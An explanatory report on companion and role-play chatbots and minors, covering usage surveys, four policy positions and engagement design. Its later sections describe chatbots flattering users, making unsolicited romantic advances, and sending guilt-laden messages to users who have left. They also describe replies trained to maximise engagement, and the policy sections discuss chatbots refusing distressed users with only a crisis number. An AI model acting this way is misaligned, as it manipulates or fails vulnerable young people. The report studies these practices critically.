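# Companion and Role-Play Chatbots and the Safety of Young People

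## What companion and role-play chatbots are, and how many young people use them

A companion chatbot is an AI product for ongoing personal conversation that plays a friend, partner or confidant. A role-play platform offers many such characters, most of them made by other users, and people move among them. Both run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text they are given. The idea appeared in toys and games decades earlier. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) trace it back through Furby (1998) and Hello Barbie (2015), which followed scripts and only seemed to learn. A language model needs no script, so the conversation can cover almost any subject and last as long as the user likes.

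Character.AI is the best-documented of these services. Blake and colleagues give figures of more than 20 million monthly users and more than 10 million characters. The company ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025 and went bankrupt in October 2026, but much of what researchers know about minors' use of character chat comes from the years when the company allowed it.

### How a character chat works

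A character is mostly text. On Character.AI, its maker supplies a name, a description, a greeting and a longer definition, which can include sample dialogue. This text serves as the prompt, the instructions that the language model receives before it writes anything.

Suppose a 15-year-old wants to tell stories set in a lighthouse. She creates a character called Captain Wren and describes him as a gruff retired keeper who likes puns and never leaves his island. She adds a line or two showing how he talks, and a greeting in which he tells his visitor to wipe her boots. Then she types that she has brought him a sandwich and that fog is coming in. The software combines the company's standing instructions, Wren's description, the greeting, her message and any notes saved from earlier sessions, such as that the visitor is called Ada and dislikes gulls, into a single document that ends where Wren's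 next line belongs. The model calculates which words are likely to follow, picks one, adds it to the document and repeats the process until the line is complete. In that line, Wren takes the sandwich, makes a pun about the fog and tells Ada that the gulls are asleep.

When she answers, the software rebuilds the document, now a little longer. The model keeps nothing between replies, so whatever seems like memory is text that the software has put back into the document. The whole document must fit within a limit called the context window. If the window held 3,000 words, and Wren's description and the saved notes took up 400, that would leave 2,600 words for conversation, or the last 40 messages at 65 words each. Anything older is lost unless the software has saved it as a note.

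Blake and colleagues collected complaints from young users about characters that lost track of the plot, and about a character in a wheelchair who kept getting up to walk. The wheelchair error is a slightly different failure, since the character's description may still have been in the text the model was continuing. But a description only makes some continuations more likely than others, and in most of the stories a model has learned from, people walk. The influence of those stories probably also explains why characters became romantic when their makers had asked for a sibling or a friend. Because a character depends on the model as well as its description, a company can change every character at once by changing the model, without editing anything users wrote. After one such update at Replika, users said their companions had had a lobotomy.

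### Four kinds of product

Role-play platforms include Character.AI, Talkie, Chai and PolyBuzz. Their users browse a catalogue of characters, some of which are very popular. One on Character.AI, a school bully whom people enjoy arguing with, had more than 316 million chats. Replika and Nomi are closer to the older idea of an artificial friend. The user shapes and keeps one companion, and the history of their relationship is a large part of what the product offers.

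Some of the largest technology companies have put characters inside services that people already use. Meta has added them to its messaging and social apps, and MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says* noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was rolling out its own companions in the summer of 2025. A teenager who meets a character this way does not have to find or install a companion app.

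The remaining group is general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their makers built them for many tasks, but the mechanism described above is not unique to companion apps. An assistant with a warm manner and some stored notes can serve as a confidant even without a character description. General assistants have far more users than the other kinds of chatbot. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reported figures from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, showing that 59% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT and 9% had used Character.AI. A survey's result therefore depends heavily on whether it counts assistants as companions.

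### How many young people use them

The figure cited most often in public debate is 72%, from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey of teenagers for Common Sense Media, an American charity that advises families on media and technology. Respondents first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", with Character.AI and Replika as examples. Using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count, but homework helpers and tools that just answer questions did not.

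Some of the 72% of teenagers who reported using AI companions may not have done so. Asked how they used or saw AI companions, 46% of the teenagers picked "as a tool or program", while 33% picked at least one social use, such as practising conversation, emotional support, role-play, friendship or romance. A few months later, Pew found that only 64% of teenagers used chatbots of any kind, which is hard to reconcile with the 72% figure unless many respondents interpreted "companion" broadly. Common Sense Media also takes a side in the debate, having backed legislation to ban these products for minors when it announced the survey in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). These points don't make the 72% figure wrong, but it includes teenagers who had even once chatted with an AI in a way they were willing to call companionship.

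Other researchers have asked about particular uses. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) asked separately about casual conversation and about emotional support or advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, asked whether respondents had ever gone to a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Three further surveys include children as young as nine. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from the charity Common Sense Media, gave children a list of AI types that included search summaries and writing assistants but not companion apps. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the same charity's Youth AI Safety Institute, concerns AI use in free time. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use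 AI chatbots* (2026) also covers a survey of school students by the JED Foundation, a mental health organisation.

| Source | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Any use of an "AI companion", broadly defined | 72% ever; 52% at least a few times a month; 13% daily |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Casual conversation; emotional support or advice | 16%; 12% |
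| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 aged 12–21, November 2025 | Mental health advice from a chatbot | 19.2% ever |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 aged 9–17, March 2026 | Any chatbot; discussing feelings or personal problems | 67%; 37% of those who use AI |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Any AI use in free time | 65% ever; 47% of teens and 26% of tweens weekly |
| NPR, on the JED survey | 5,500 aged 9–17, published October 2026 | Chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when distressed | Nearly two-thirds |

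Surveys that ask similar questions get fairly similar answers. In Robb and Mann's survey, 12% of teenagers reported emotional or mental health support from AI companions, the same share that Pew found for chatbots. RAND's figure of 19.2% is higher partly because two-fifths of its weighted sample were aged 18 to 21, and 24.1% of that group had asked for such advice. The figures imply a share of about 16% for those aged 12 to 17. When the question is broader, the share rises to about a third. That was the total for all social uses in 2025, and in March 2026, 37% of AI users, or roughly 32% of all children in that sample, discussed feelings or personal problems.

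The JED result is much higher than these. Its category combines companionship with any use while stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, so it includes a lot of ordinary worry. For example, one 15-year-old told NPR that he repeatedly asked ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether his grades would be okay.

Regular use for emotional purposes is rarer. About one in twelve people in RAND's survey asked a chatbot for mental health advice at least monthly, or 42.8% of those who had ever asked for it. In the March 2026 census, 5% of the children who used AI talked to it about feelings or problems every day, and 5% of all the children would take such a problem to a chatbot before any adult or friend.

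Use seems to be growing. McBain and colleagues had found 13.1% seeking mental health advice a year earlier, though their question was worded slightly differently. Use also starts well below 13, the minimum age that the popular chatbots set. The Youth AI Safety Institute reported that 36% of nine-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that young adults were more likely than older adults to turn to chatbots for comfort.

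### How much time they spend

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) used device logs instead of surveys, which depend on what people remember and will admit. It covered 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed Aura, a commercial monitoring app, on the children's devices. Between September 2024 and April 2025, 31.9% of them used a generative AI app, a category that includes ChatGPT and homework tools as well as companions. The median user spent 0.18 minutes (11 seconds) a day on these apps, which would total around 25 minutes over the roughly 141 days of records per child.

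The 2,072 users spent a mean of 2.37 minutes a day on the apps, thirteen times the median, because a few children used them a great deal. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day, about 3.5% of the group's total time.

Character.AI's own figures for time spent are much higher than those in the logs, possibly because they are averages over different groups of people. Blake and colleagues cite the co-founder Noam Shazeer for an average of about two hours a day, and a later company figure of 75 minutes. They don't say who is counted in either average, which matters more than anything else here. Imagine a hundred teenagers who have ever opened a role-play app. On a given Tuesday, four of them open it and each stays for two hours. A company that divides the total by the number of people who used the app that day gets two hours. A researcher who divides it by everyone who ever tried the app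 gets 4.8 minutes, and the median teenager spent no time on it. If Shazeer's figure is an average over people active on the day, as is common in company reporting, it can be consistent with the logs.

The figures were also measured differently. Apart from some network data on ChatGPT, Maheux and colleagues counted only time spent actively typing, and a user in a role-play may spend longer reading than writing. If typing took a quarter of each session, the 4.8 minutes in the example would be recorded as 1.2. Their method recognises apps by their app-store identity, so it probably missed children using Character.AI's website, and families who pay for monitoring software may not be typical. The company's averages include adults. A newer survey figure falls in between. Children who had used AI on the previous day spent about an hour with it, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute.

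So the logs understate time spent, possibly by several times, but no plausible correction would raise the typical child's use from 11 seconds to two hours. In the same logs, PolyBuzz reached 2.7% of the children, Character.AI 2.0%, Talkie 0.9% and Chai 0.4%. If no child used more than one, the seven companionship apps with ten or more users reached 6.5% in total. The sample includes many children under 13, and Pew's 9% for Character.AI is probably more accurate for teenagers. Even so, most of the 72% of teenagers who told Robb and Mann that they had used AI companions must have meant a general assistant, or a brief try at something else.

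The time that committed users spend on companion apps is much less clear. Maheux and colleagues give times for all generative AI combined, so the child who spent nearly three hours a day could have been on PolyBuzz or ChatGPT. In Robb and Mann's survey, 6% of companion users said they spent more time with AI companions than with friends, while 80% said they spent more time with friends.

### What they use them for

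Entertainment is the reason teenagers most often give for using companions. In Robb and Mann's survey, companion users could choose up to three reasons from a list. 30% said that it was entertaining and 28% that they were curious about the technology. Advice came next (18%), then constant availability (17%) and the absence of judgement (14%), and 12% said they could tell a companion things they would not tell friends or family. Fewer than one in ten chose relief from loneliness, though teenagers may be less willing to admit to loneliness than to say they use companions for entertainment.

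The closest look at what young people do with characters is Blake and colleagues' study of Character.AI's official server for its users on Discord, a chat service. They read 4,172 self-introductions and then 148 posts by users under 18 about features, complaints and characters they had made. Half of the introductions gave an age between 13 and 17. A third gave no age, so about 74% of those that did were in that range. These were enthusiasts, a small part of the platform's users, and nobody could check their ages. The study shows the range of uses among keen young users, but not how common each use is elsewhere.

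The researchers sorted the motives into three groups. Restoration means seeking comfort or release. Young users made "comfort bots" for exam nerves, period pain, a house move or a break-up, usually based on a favourite fictional character and seldom on a psychologist. Exploration covers creative uses, such as running an adventure with a whole cast in one chat window, remixing a video game so that its soldiers open a bakery, or working out plots for stories to publish elsewhere. One teenager had written three books' worth about a half-blood cursed spirit. Transformation covers role-play about the user's own identity and life. Some users made clones of themselves, and a 14-year-old built three "fake friends" who leave the user out.

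One person could use chatbots for all of these purposes. A 14-year-old described making characters for role-play, going to them at other times to vent, and sometimes just causing chaos. Blake and colleagues also sorted the characters into seven types by function: the Soother, who reassures; the Narrator, who runs a story with many parts; the Trickster, for taboo jokes and bad behaviour; the Icon, based on a celebrity or taken from a fandom; the Dark Soul, for sad and angry plots; the Proxy, who stands in for someone the user knows; and the Mirror, who resembles the user.

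Most of these young people switched between characters as their tastes in shows and games changed, and 59% of the under-18s had made at least one character themselves. Many also complained about unwanted romance, including advances from adult characters toward the underage characters they were playing. These findings don't fit the common picture of a lonely teenager in a romance with a chatbot. However, young people are less likely to admit to such a romance on an official server, where moderators and peers can see their posts, and the study had no access to the chats themselves. In Robb and Mann's survey, which was more private, 8% of teenagers reported romantic or flirtatious use.

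## Four views on young people and companion chatbots

Hardly anyone in this debate wants children to use companion chatbots without any protection. Even Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes most current bills, accepts in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that recent suicides show a clear need for effective regulation. People disagree about whether the danger lies in the relationship that a companion offers, in careless design, in particular conversations that go wrong, or in the shortage of other help for a teenager in distress. They therefore favor different remedies, although several of the groups below support more than one.

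### Keep minors out

Common Sense Media has said since April 2025 that nobody under 18 should use a companion app. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, argues in *Why AI ‘Companions’ Are Not Kids’ Friends* (2025) that the main danger is the emotional attachment that keeps people using these apps, because adolescents are still learning to set boundaries in relationships and to think critically about what they hear.

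On this view, better filters would help only a little. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) divides the harms into three layers: missing guardrails, designs that create dependence, and damage to social development. Filters address the first. A 14-year-old boy might talk every evening to a character whose filter blocks everything sexual or violent. The character could still agree that his classmates are unfair and that he was right to stay home on Saturday. He can use it at any hour and never has to do anything for it in return. No single message would look wrong to a moderator, but by spring he may have stopped trying to make friends. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a more dangerous version of this pattern, in which a chatbot mirrors a user's emotions turn by turn and tends to agree with whatever the user believes. The article calls for a ban on companion products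 for under-18s.

In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, the reviewers accepted that role-play could encourage creativity and that a teenager might tell a character something they were not ready to tell anyone else. But they concluded that "you can't separate the good from the bad." The same service offers poems, advice and romance, and whether a conversation helps depends on how vulnerable the user is and how well she keeps it apart from her human relationships. A company can't easily see those things, and a 15-year-old may be a poor judge of them. The reviewers also pointed out that the company is a third party in every chat and would go out of business if users stopped coming back.

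Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want to put this position into federal law with the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors. In *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), Hawley objects to chatbots that build relationships with children through "fake empathy" and asks for "bright-line rules." Such rules have the practical advantage that no official has to read a child's conversations and decide whether the relationship is healthy. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026. Blumenthal told the committee that Congress had learned from social media not to let companies regulate themselves, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. Supporters also see no need to wait for long-term studies. Fortune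 (2025) quoted a statement by Nina Vasan of Stanford's Brainstorm lab, who advised on the Common Sense Media tests, calling for prevention before a possible public mental health crisis.

Some of the senators' evidence is weaker than their argument. Chris Murphy, a cosponsor, said at the bill's launch that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship. The closest survey figure is Robb and Mann's 72%, but only a third of the teenagers in that survey reported any social use. The argument could still hold without Murphy's number, because severe harm to a small share of users might be reason enough for a ban. But its supporters would then have to show that narrower rules could not protect those users, since a ban also takes the product away from everyone else.

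It is also unclear whether Common Sense Media thinks the danger is permanent. Robb and Mann wrote that the peril of companions outweighs their potential "at least in their current form", which suggests that another form might be acceptable. CalMatters (2026) reported that the charity had planned a California ballot measure with new bans on which AI systems children could use. In January 2026 it merged this with a rival measure from OpenAI. Common Sense Media (2026) said the joint version would prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance. This was probably a compromise rather than a change of mind, since in June Common Sense Media (2026) repeated that AI companionship was not safe for anyone under 18. Still, rules against dependency can make a chatbot acceptable only if a company can remove the attachment and keep the rest, which those who argue for a ban deny.

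The case for a ban also depends on minors ending up somewhere safer. In 2025 the charity's reviewers suggested that a general assistant might be less risky to talk to than a companion. In October 2026, however, the charity rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" too, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted. If general assistants are also unsafe, keeping minors off companion apps could simply shift them to another unsafe product.

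### Allow access, but make companies answer for design

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, draws a different lesson from that rating. It would let minors use chatbots but place a duty of care on the companies, which is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Its analyst Allie Maloney argues that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. Most existing protections are therefore promises, which companies can withdraw if they hinder growth. Maloney cites a count in which large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. This is some evidence about corporate promises, but little about children's products in particular. Leaked documents are more relevant, as they show that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim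 of improving retention.

The group's policy director, Brandie Nonnecke, compares chatbots with toys and cars in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (2026). Negligence law already requires companies to design products with reasonable care, and several parents have sued chatbot developers under it. But courts act only after harm has happened. Congress passed safety laws for cars and consumer products so that manufacturers would look for foreseeable dangers in advance, and Nonnecke wants the same for chatbots. A general duty also means that legislators don't need to predict every harmful feature, because the company has to find them itself. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, from the privacy group EPIC, similarly treats chatbots as products that might be dangerous, like a phone charger that could start a fire, and does not ban them.

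The comparison works better for some harms than for others. Engineers can crash a car into a wall and measure the forces on a dummy, and a tester can pose as a suicidal 13-year-old and check whether the chatbot offers help. But nobody has an agreed measure of how much attachment to a character is too much, or a pre-release test that would show that a boy will make fewer friends next year. A duty of care can therefore address missing guardrails fairly well but is poorly suited to slow damage to social development. Ambrose adds that companies facing such a vague duty would protect themselves by blocking helpful conversations about mental health, eating disorders and sexuality. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to publish safety evaluations, which would make the duty less vague, but only for harms that people know how to evaluate.

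Nonnecke also hopes that safety will become a selling point, as it did for cars once the US government gave them star ratings. But the people who read car ratings also choose the car, whereas parents often don't choose their teenagers' chatbots. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the Senate that seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, but only 37% of their parents knew (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). Maloney expects some teenagers to move to apps with fewer safeguards. If they do, a company that makes its companion more cautious could lose users to one that doesn't. Neither company would then have much reason to compete on safety until the law applied to both.

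The group makes a more specific proposal in *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*. By default, a chatbot used by a minor would consistently identify itself as an automated system, express no emotions, promise no loyalty and avoid simulating a personality. A verified guardian could change the setting, and a company could offer a personified style from the start if its safety testing had satisfied the Federal Trade Commission. The group bases the proposal on the claim that the main uses of AI for minors, information and creative work, do not need a human persona.

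That is plausible for homework but not for role-play. Under the default setting, the girl who invented Captain Wren could get help with the plot of her lighthouse story, but the chatbot could not play a gruff keeper with her, and the personality is what she came for. On a role-play platform, the proposal is therefore close to a ban that a parent can lift, at least until the company has passed its tests. It allows much more access to general assistants than to companions, and this view is closer to the first than the slogans suggest.

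### Rely on transparency, targeted safeguards and parents

The think tank ITIF thinks both approaches would do damage. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* lists what young people would lose: a place to practise social skills, advice, emotional support at any hour, and room to explore sides of their personality they would rather not show at school. Ambrose adds that more than half of rural America is short of mental health professionals, and taking away chatbots would not give teenagers there access to a therapist.

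A ban also affects adults, because a service must check their ages too in order to exclude minors. Accurate methods tend to require identity documents, which people may not have or may not want to hand over. ITIF expects courts to find that such laws restrict too much lawful speech. Many children would get round the checks anyway. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) also objects that the bill gives parents no way to consent and treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike.

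These points reflect Ambrose's view that fears about chatbots are the latest in a series that included television, video games and social media. Ambrose also says that research does not support the word "addiction." A rule that suits cigarettes may not suit chatbots, because chatbots differ greatly from one another while every brand of cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds. One-sided attachments are also ordinary, as when children love Elmo or adults follow Taylor Swift.

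Instead of a ban, Ambrose proposes that device makers offer a "child flag", which a parent sets once to tell apps that the user is a minor. Parents would get controls over time, content, rewards and flattery. Companies would have to follow a protocol when a child mentions suicide, and disclose paid content in a chatbot's answers. Others take a similar approach. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* calls for regular safety disclosures and for custodial accounts that let parents monitor their children's use. According to Tech Policy Press, four senators from both parties have introduced the CHATBOT Act, which combines parental controls and consent with transparency rules.

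In the text of the GUARD Act that the U.S. Congress published in May 2026, the age checks apply to AI companions, not to every chatbot. But the definition of a companion is broad enough that it could include a general assistant that responds warmly when users disclose their feelings. If courts read the definition broadly, a large part of the adult population would have to prove its age. Under a narrow reading, ITIF's objection applies to adults who use companion apps.

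The same uncertainty affects the benefits. ITIF describes what young people would lose under a ban by citing the 72% figure, which includes many users of general assistants, and its examples include tutors and coaches. A ban on companion apps alone would leave most of these uses unaffected, so the loss ITIF describes is large only if the ban is broad.

The reliance on parents is a bigger problem. Common Sense Media reported in June 2026 that nearly half of children had never talked with their parents about AI safety, and Torney's 37% figure is consistent with that. A child flag protects only children whose parents set it, and the children who are most alone with a chatbot may well have parents who won't. Ambrose recognises part of this problem, warning that stored chat logs could endanger children whose parents do not have their interests at heart. ITIF therefore disagrees with the America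 First Policy Institute, which wants parents to be able to watch. Whether a parent can read the conversation or only set a time limit matters a great deal to a 16-year-old with questions about sexuality.

Ambrose's defence of flattery is also incomplete, because ITIF's argument needs the further premise that what young users like is roughly what is good for them. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* that found users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that people are likely to enjoy affirming language in a safe system. They may, but a preference for bad advice is usually a reason to doubt that customers can look after themselves, and Common Sense Media has this worry about adolescents.

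### Build chatbots that lead to help

Jessica Schleider, a researcher at Northwestern University, and Rob Morris, who runs the mental health organisation Koko, think the argument over young people's access to chatbots comes too late. In *Debate* (2026), they point out that adolescents already take their distress to chatbots, often because they want privacy and cannot get or afford other care. More than half of young Americans with mental health needs receive no support. Schleider and Morris think the useful question is what a chatbot should do when a distressed adolescent turns to it.

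When a young user is in distress, Schleider and Morris want the chatbot to offer a single-session intervention, a short structured exercise completed outside the chat. A 16-year-old might type at one in the morning that she ruins everything and nothing will change. Many systems would refuse to continue, or give her a crisis number. That may protect the company, but she might feel dismissed, and she might not be able to start therapy without her parents. A chatbot could also talk with her for two hours in the manner of a therapist, but nobody has tested this and it could deepen her dependence. In one randomised study, users who received a single-session exercise were more than twice as likely to use crisis resources as those who received the standard crisis-line response. In another trial, two online exercises reduced adolescents' depressive symptoms three months later.

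Schleider and Morris also doubt the value of reminding users that a chatbot is not human, a measure included in many bills. They know of no clear evidence that problems arise because users think the chatbot is human, or that repeated reminders make use safer. The GUARD Act requires such disclosures, and the default setting proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation depends partly on them. Ambrose, who agrees with Schleider and Morris on little else about regulation, expects users to click past these notices as they do with cookie banners.

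The trials support the exercises, but they don't show that a chatbot can recognise the right moment, or that a girl in the middle of a conversation will leave it for a worksheet. This is the new part of the proposal, and it remains a hypothesis. The essay also exaggerates how settled the habit is when it says a sizable minority of adolescents use these tools for hours each day. In the device logs of Maheux and colleagues, which the essay cites for the number of young users, only a few children used the apps heavily, and most had a habit they could still drop. Use also depends on what companies offer, so legislators don't have to treat it as fixed.

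The proposal concerns general-purpose chatbots and would be harder to carry out on a companion app. A character that stops to recommend an exercise interrupts the role-play, and a company that sells time with characters would be sending its customers elsewhere. Schleider and Morris disclose that Koko has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI. These partnerships give Morris a financial interest in the idea, but they also suggest that at least one companion company was willing to pay for something like it. A legislator could combine the proposal with any of the other views, for example by banning companions for minors and requiring general assistants to offer tested exercises.

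### The platforms' own case

Role-play platforms present themselves as creative entertainment. They argue that a character is part of a story the user helps to write, and that nobody expects a novel or a video game to meet clinical standards. Fiction for teenagers has long included bullies, death and unsuitable love affairs. If role-play chatbots are comparable to fiction, platforms need age ratings and limits on explicit content, but much of the language of therapy and dependence doesn't apply to them.

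Part of this is well founded. Much of what Blake and colleagues' young users did was creative, and even Common Sense Media's reviewers saw promise in role-play. But the claim depends on the assumption that a fictional frame keeps the user at a distance. Unlike a lighthouse keeper in a novel, who says the same words to every reader, Captain Wren answers Ada by name. If she tells him that her parents are separating, the model will produce his reply to that as well, and nothing in the software will mark where the story stopped.

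The companies have also offered more than stories. Common Sense Media noted in its assessment that Character.AI described itself as a platform for "personalized AI", and that its characters could act as friends, mentors and romantic partners. The entertainment defence is stronger for an adventure with a large cast than for a single character who remembers the user's bad day and asks about it the next day. A platform can offer both, and the same user may want both.

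### The facts in dispute

Much of the argument depends on whether a company can remove attachment and still offer something young people want. If it can, design rules may be enough, and Common Sense Media's qualification about the "current form" of companions matters in practice. If most users come for attachment, the choice is closer to either allowing companions for young people or barring them. The question is hard to answer partly because a chatbot uses the same stored notes to recall personal details and to follow a story. Issues in Science and Technology (2025) lists the recall of personal details from months earlier among the features that create an illusion of intimacy, but the young users in Blake and colleagues' research complained when characters forgot the plot.

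A duty of care also depends on the company being able to pay for testing, moderation and any damages, and Character.AI went bankrupt. Maloney reports that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million, so the technology may outlast the company that families wanted to hold responsible. Nonnecke says small companies would face a proportionate standard, but a company with a dozen employees can have a million teenage users, and having few staff doesn't reduce the risk to those users.

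Whether companion chatbots harm minors depends partly on which minors and which harms are considered. An average effect near zero could hide serious harm to a few users, who might also be the ones who would miss the product most. Some advocates disagree with Common Sense Media about how to define harm. LAist reported on a letter in which two Californian groups objected that Common Sense Media's joint measure with OpenAI focused on "severe harms" and so ignored emotional distress caused by companions. People also disagree about what to do while the evidence is thin, and better studies would narrow this disagreement but not end it. Vasan wants prevention first, while Ambrose wants research funded before legislators put possible benefits at risk.

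Each side tends to trust the safeguard that its own proposal depends on. Those who favour a ban doubt filters and rely on age checks, while ITIF takes roughly the opposite view. Steyer reported that the age gates on Nomi and Replika were as easy to bypass as the teenage safeguards on Character.AI, which is a problem for both sides. The middle positions share this problem, because a company cannot apply a special setting for minors unless it knows which users are minors.

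The last dispute is over which products the rules should cover. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned in its comments on a New York bill (2026) that the wording would cover AI tutors, language apps and research tools. Such warnings can be correct and also serve the interests of the companies that make them. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. Defining companions by their maker's stated purpose would leave out the assistants that many teenagers confide in, while defining them by how they behave in conversation could cover almost any friendly chatbot.

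## How the products keep users talking

Some of users' attachment to companion apps comes from features that any mobile game might have, such as daily rewards and notifications. A company could switch these off without changing the characters. The rest comes from what the characters write, which is harder to separate from the product.

Researchers often call such features dark patterns, meaning designs that benefit a company but work against the user's interests. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), an audit of five companion apps, applies the term whether or not the designer intended harm. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) uses a narrower definition for patterns that capture attention, which must take up time "against the person's will". Under that definition, a feature that keeps a teenager writing a story until midnight would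 count if the teenager had tried to stop at ten, but not if they were happy to keep writing.

### From a shared clip to a daily habit

Teenagers can come across a character before they open any app. Blake and colleagues describe young people on TikTok sharing characters they had made and clips of funny conversations, which gave Character.AI free advertising. The company also sent users emails from new characters to get them to try more of its catalogue. To gain similar publicity, Paradot and HiWaifu give virtual currency to users who invite friends, and Linky gives it to users who follow the app on TikTok or YouTube.

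Users also create most of the characters on role-play platforms. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot give users currency for making characters, with more for popular ones, and show how much each character is used. This gives users a reason to write characters that people return to, whether funny or needy.

The chat then opens with the character's greeting, so a new user's first message is a reply. Meta has treated these first exchanges as especially important. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on the characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) made sure that at least 10% of the conversations they selected for training were first exchanges. In the five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested, characters spoke almost at once of a connection with the user, and they often spoke of longing.

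Many apps let users press a button to replace a dull reply with another. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe this feature on Chai, their company's role-play platform, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. It is one of the few features in this section that give users more control, but the company also learns from it which replies disappointed them.

A chatbot's memory of past conversations starts to matter after a few days. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman said she was convinced that her companion cared because he would suddenly bring up a small detail from days before. A man whose family did not understand his autism had a companion with the same history, and thought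 the relationship was well worth $40. Some apps charge for the memories. Paradot told testers that it was creating memories, but when they tapped to read those memories, it showed them an offer to upgrade.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found similar accounts in 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. The companion's memory gave users a sense of a shared past, and some writers felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers could not verify the writers' ages and had searched for posts about attachment and distress, so the study can't show how common these feelings are.

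Chatbots also keep users coming back by agreeing with them. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study turned to her companion chatbot more often because it reliably took her side against her boyfriend. Another told hers that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it answered that retreating was "a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. This sycophancy probably works best at retaining the people who most need someone to disagree with them.

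Romance is a less reliable way to keep users talking. A Character.AI character more or less proposed to one participant, and a ChatGPT companion began flirting with another before he had suggested it. But the woman whose companion sided with her also complained that it turned every subject to sex, even after they had argued about it. Blake and colleagues' young users made the same complaint, so if companies designed this behavior to keep users talking, they designed it clumsily.

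Some apps also message users who have left. After one woman told her Character.AI companion about her real boyfriend and went to visit him, the app sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else. One read "I could be better." Linky sent its testers many unsolicited messages without making clear which came from humans and which from characters. All five apps in the audit prompted users to return regularly, some by having the character express worry about their absence.

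Rauh and colleagues also recorded many features borrowed from games. They tested new accounts in November 2025, so the apps may have changed since.

| Feature | Apps where Rauh and colleagues recorded it |
|---|---|
| Virtual currency | Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu, Nomi |
| Currency for opening the app each day | Replika, Linky, Paradot |
| Relationship levels that unlock features | Replika, Linky, Paradot |
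| Currency for trying particular features | Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu |
| Currency for switching on notifications | Linky, Paradot |
| Random card draws paid for with currency | Linky |
| Questions or pleas when the user says they will unsubscribe | Replika, Linky, Nomi |

Linky placed its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users saw the paid plans whenever they collected it. Streaks, which count consecutive days of use, appear less often in these studies, though Blake and colleagues mention that Tolans, an app that offers digital friends, has them.

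Daily rewards are certainly designed to keep users talking. Such features also seem removable, since Nomi has no levels, games or shop and was still among the five companion apps with the most users when Rauh and colleagues chose their sample.

### Training a model to get an answer

What a character writes is harder to trace to a decision by the company. The most detailed early account is the 2023 paper from Chai, which used GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by current standards. Irvine and colleagues first trained GPT-J further on novels, because training it on ordinary conversations had made it bland. They then trained a smaller model, called a reward model, to estimate whether a reply would engage the user.

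The developers trained a reward model to score the chatbot's replies. Paying people to judge replies would have been slow, so they used data on users' behaviour instead. The data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot, with a record of whether the user had kept talking, asked for a different reply or given a star rating. On the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies at each turn, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. In randomised comparisons with the same chatbot without the reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer, and over 30% more new users were still active after 30 days.

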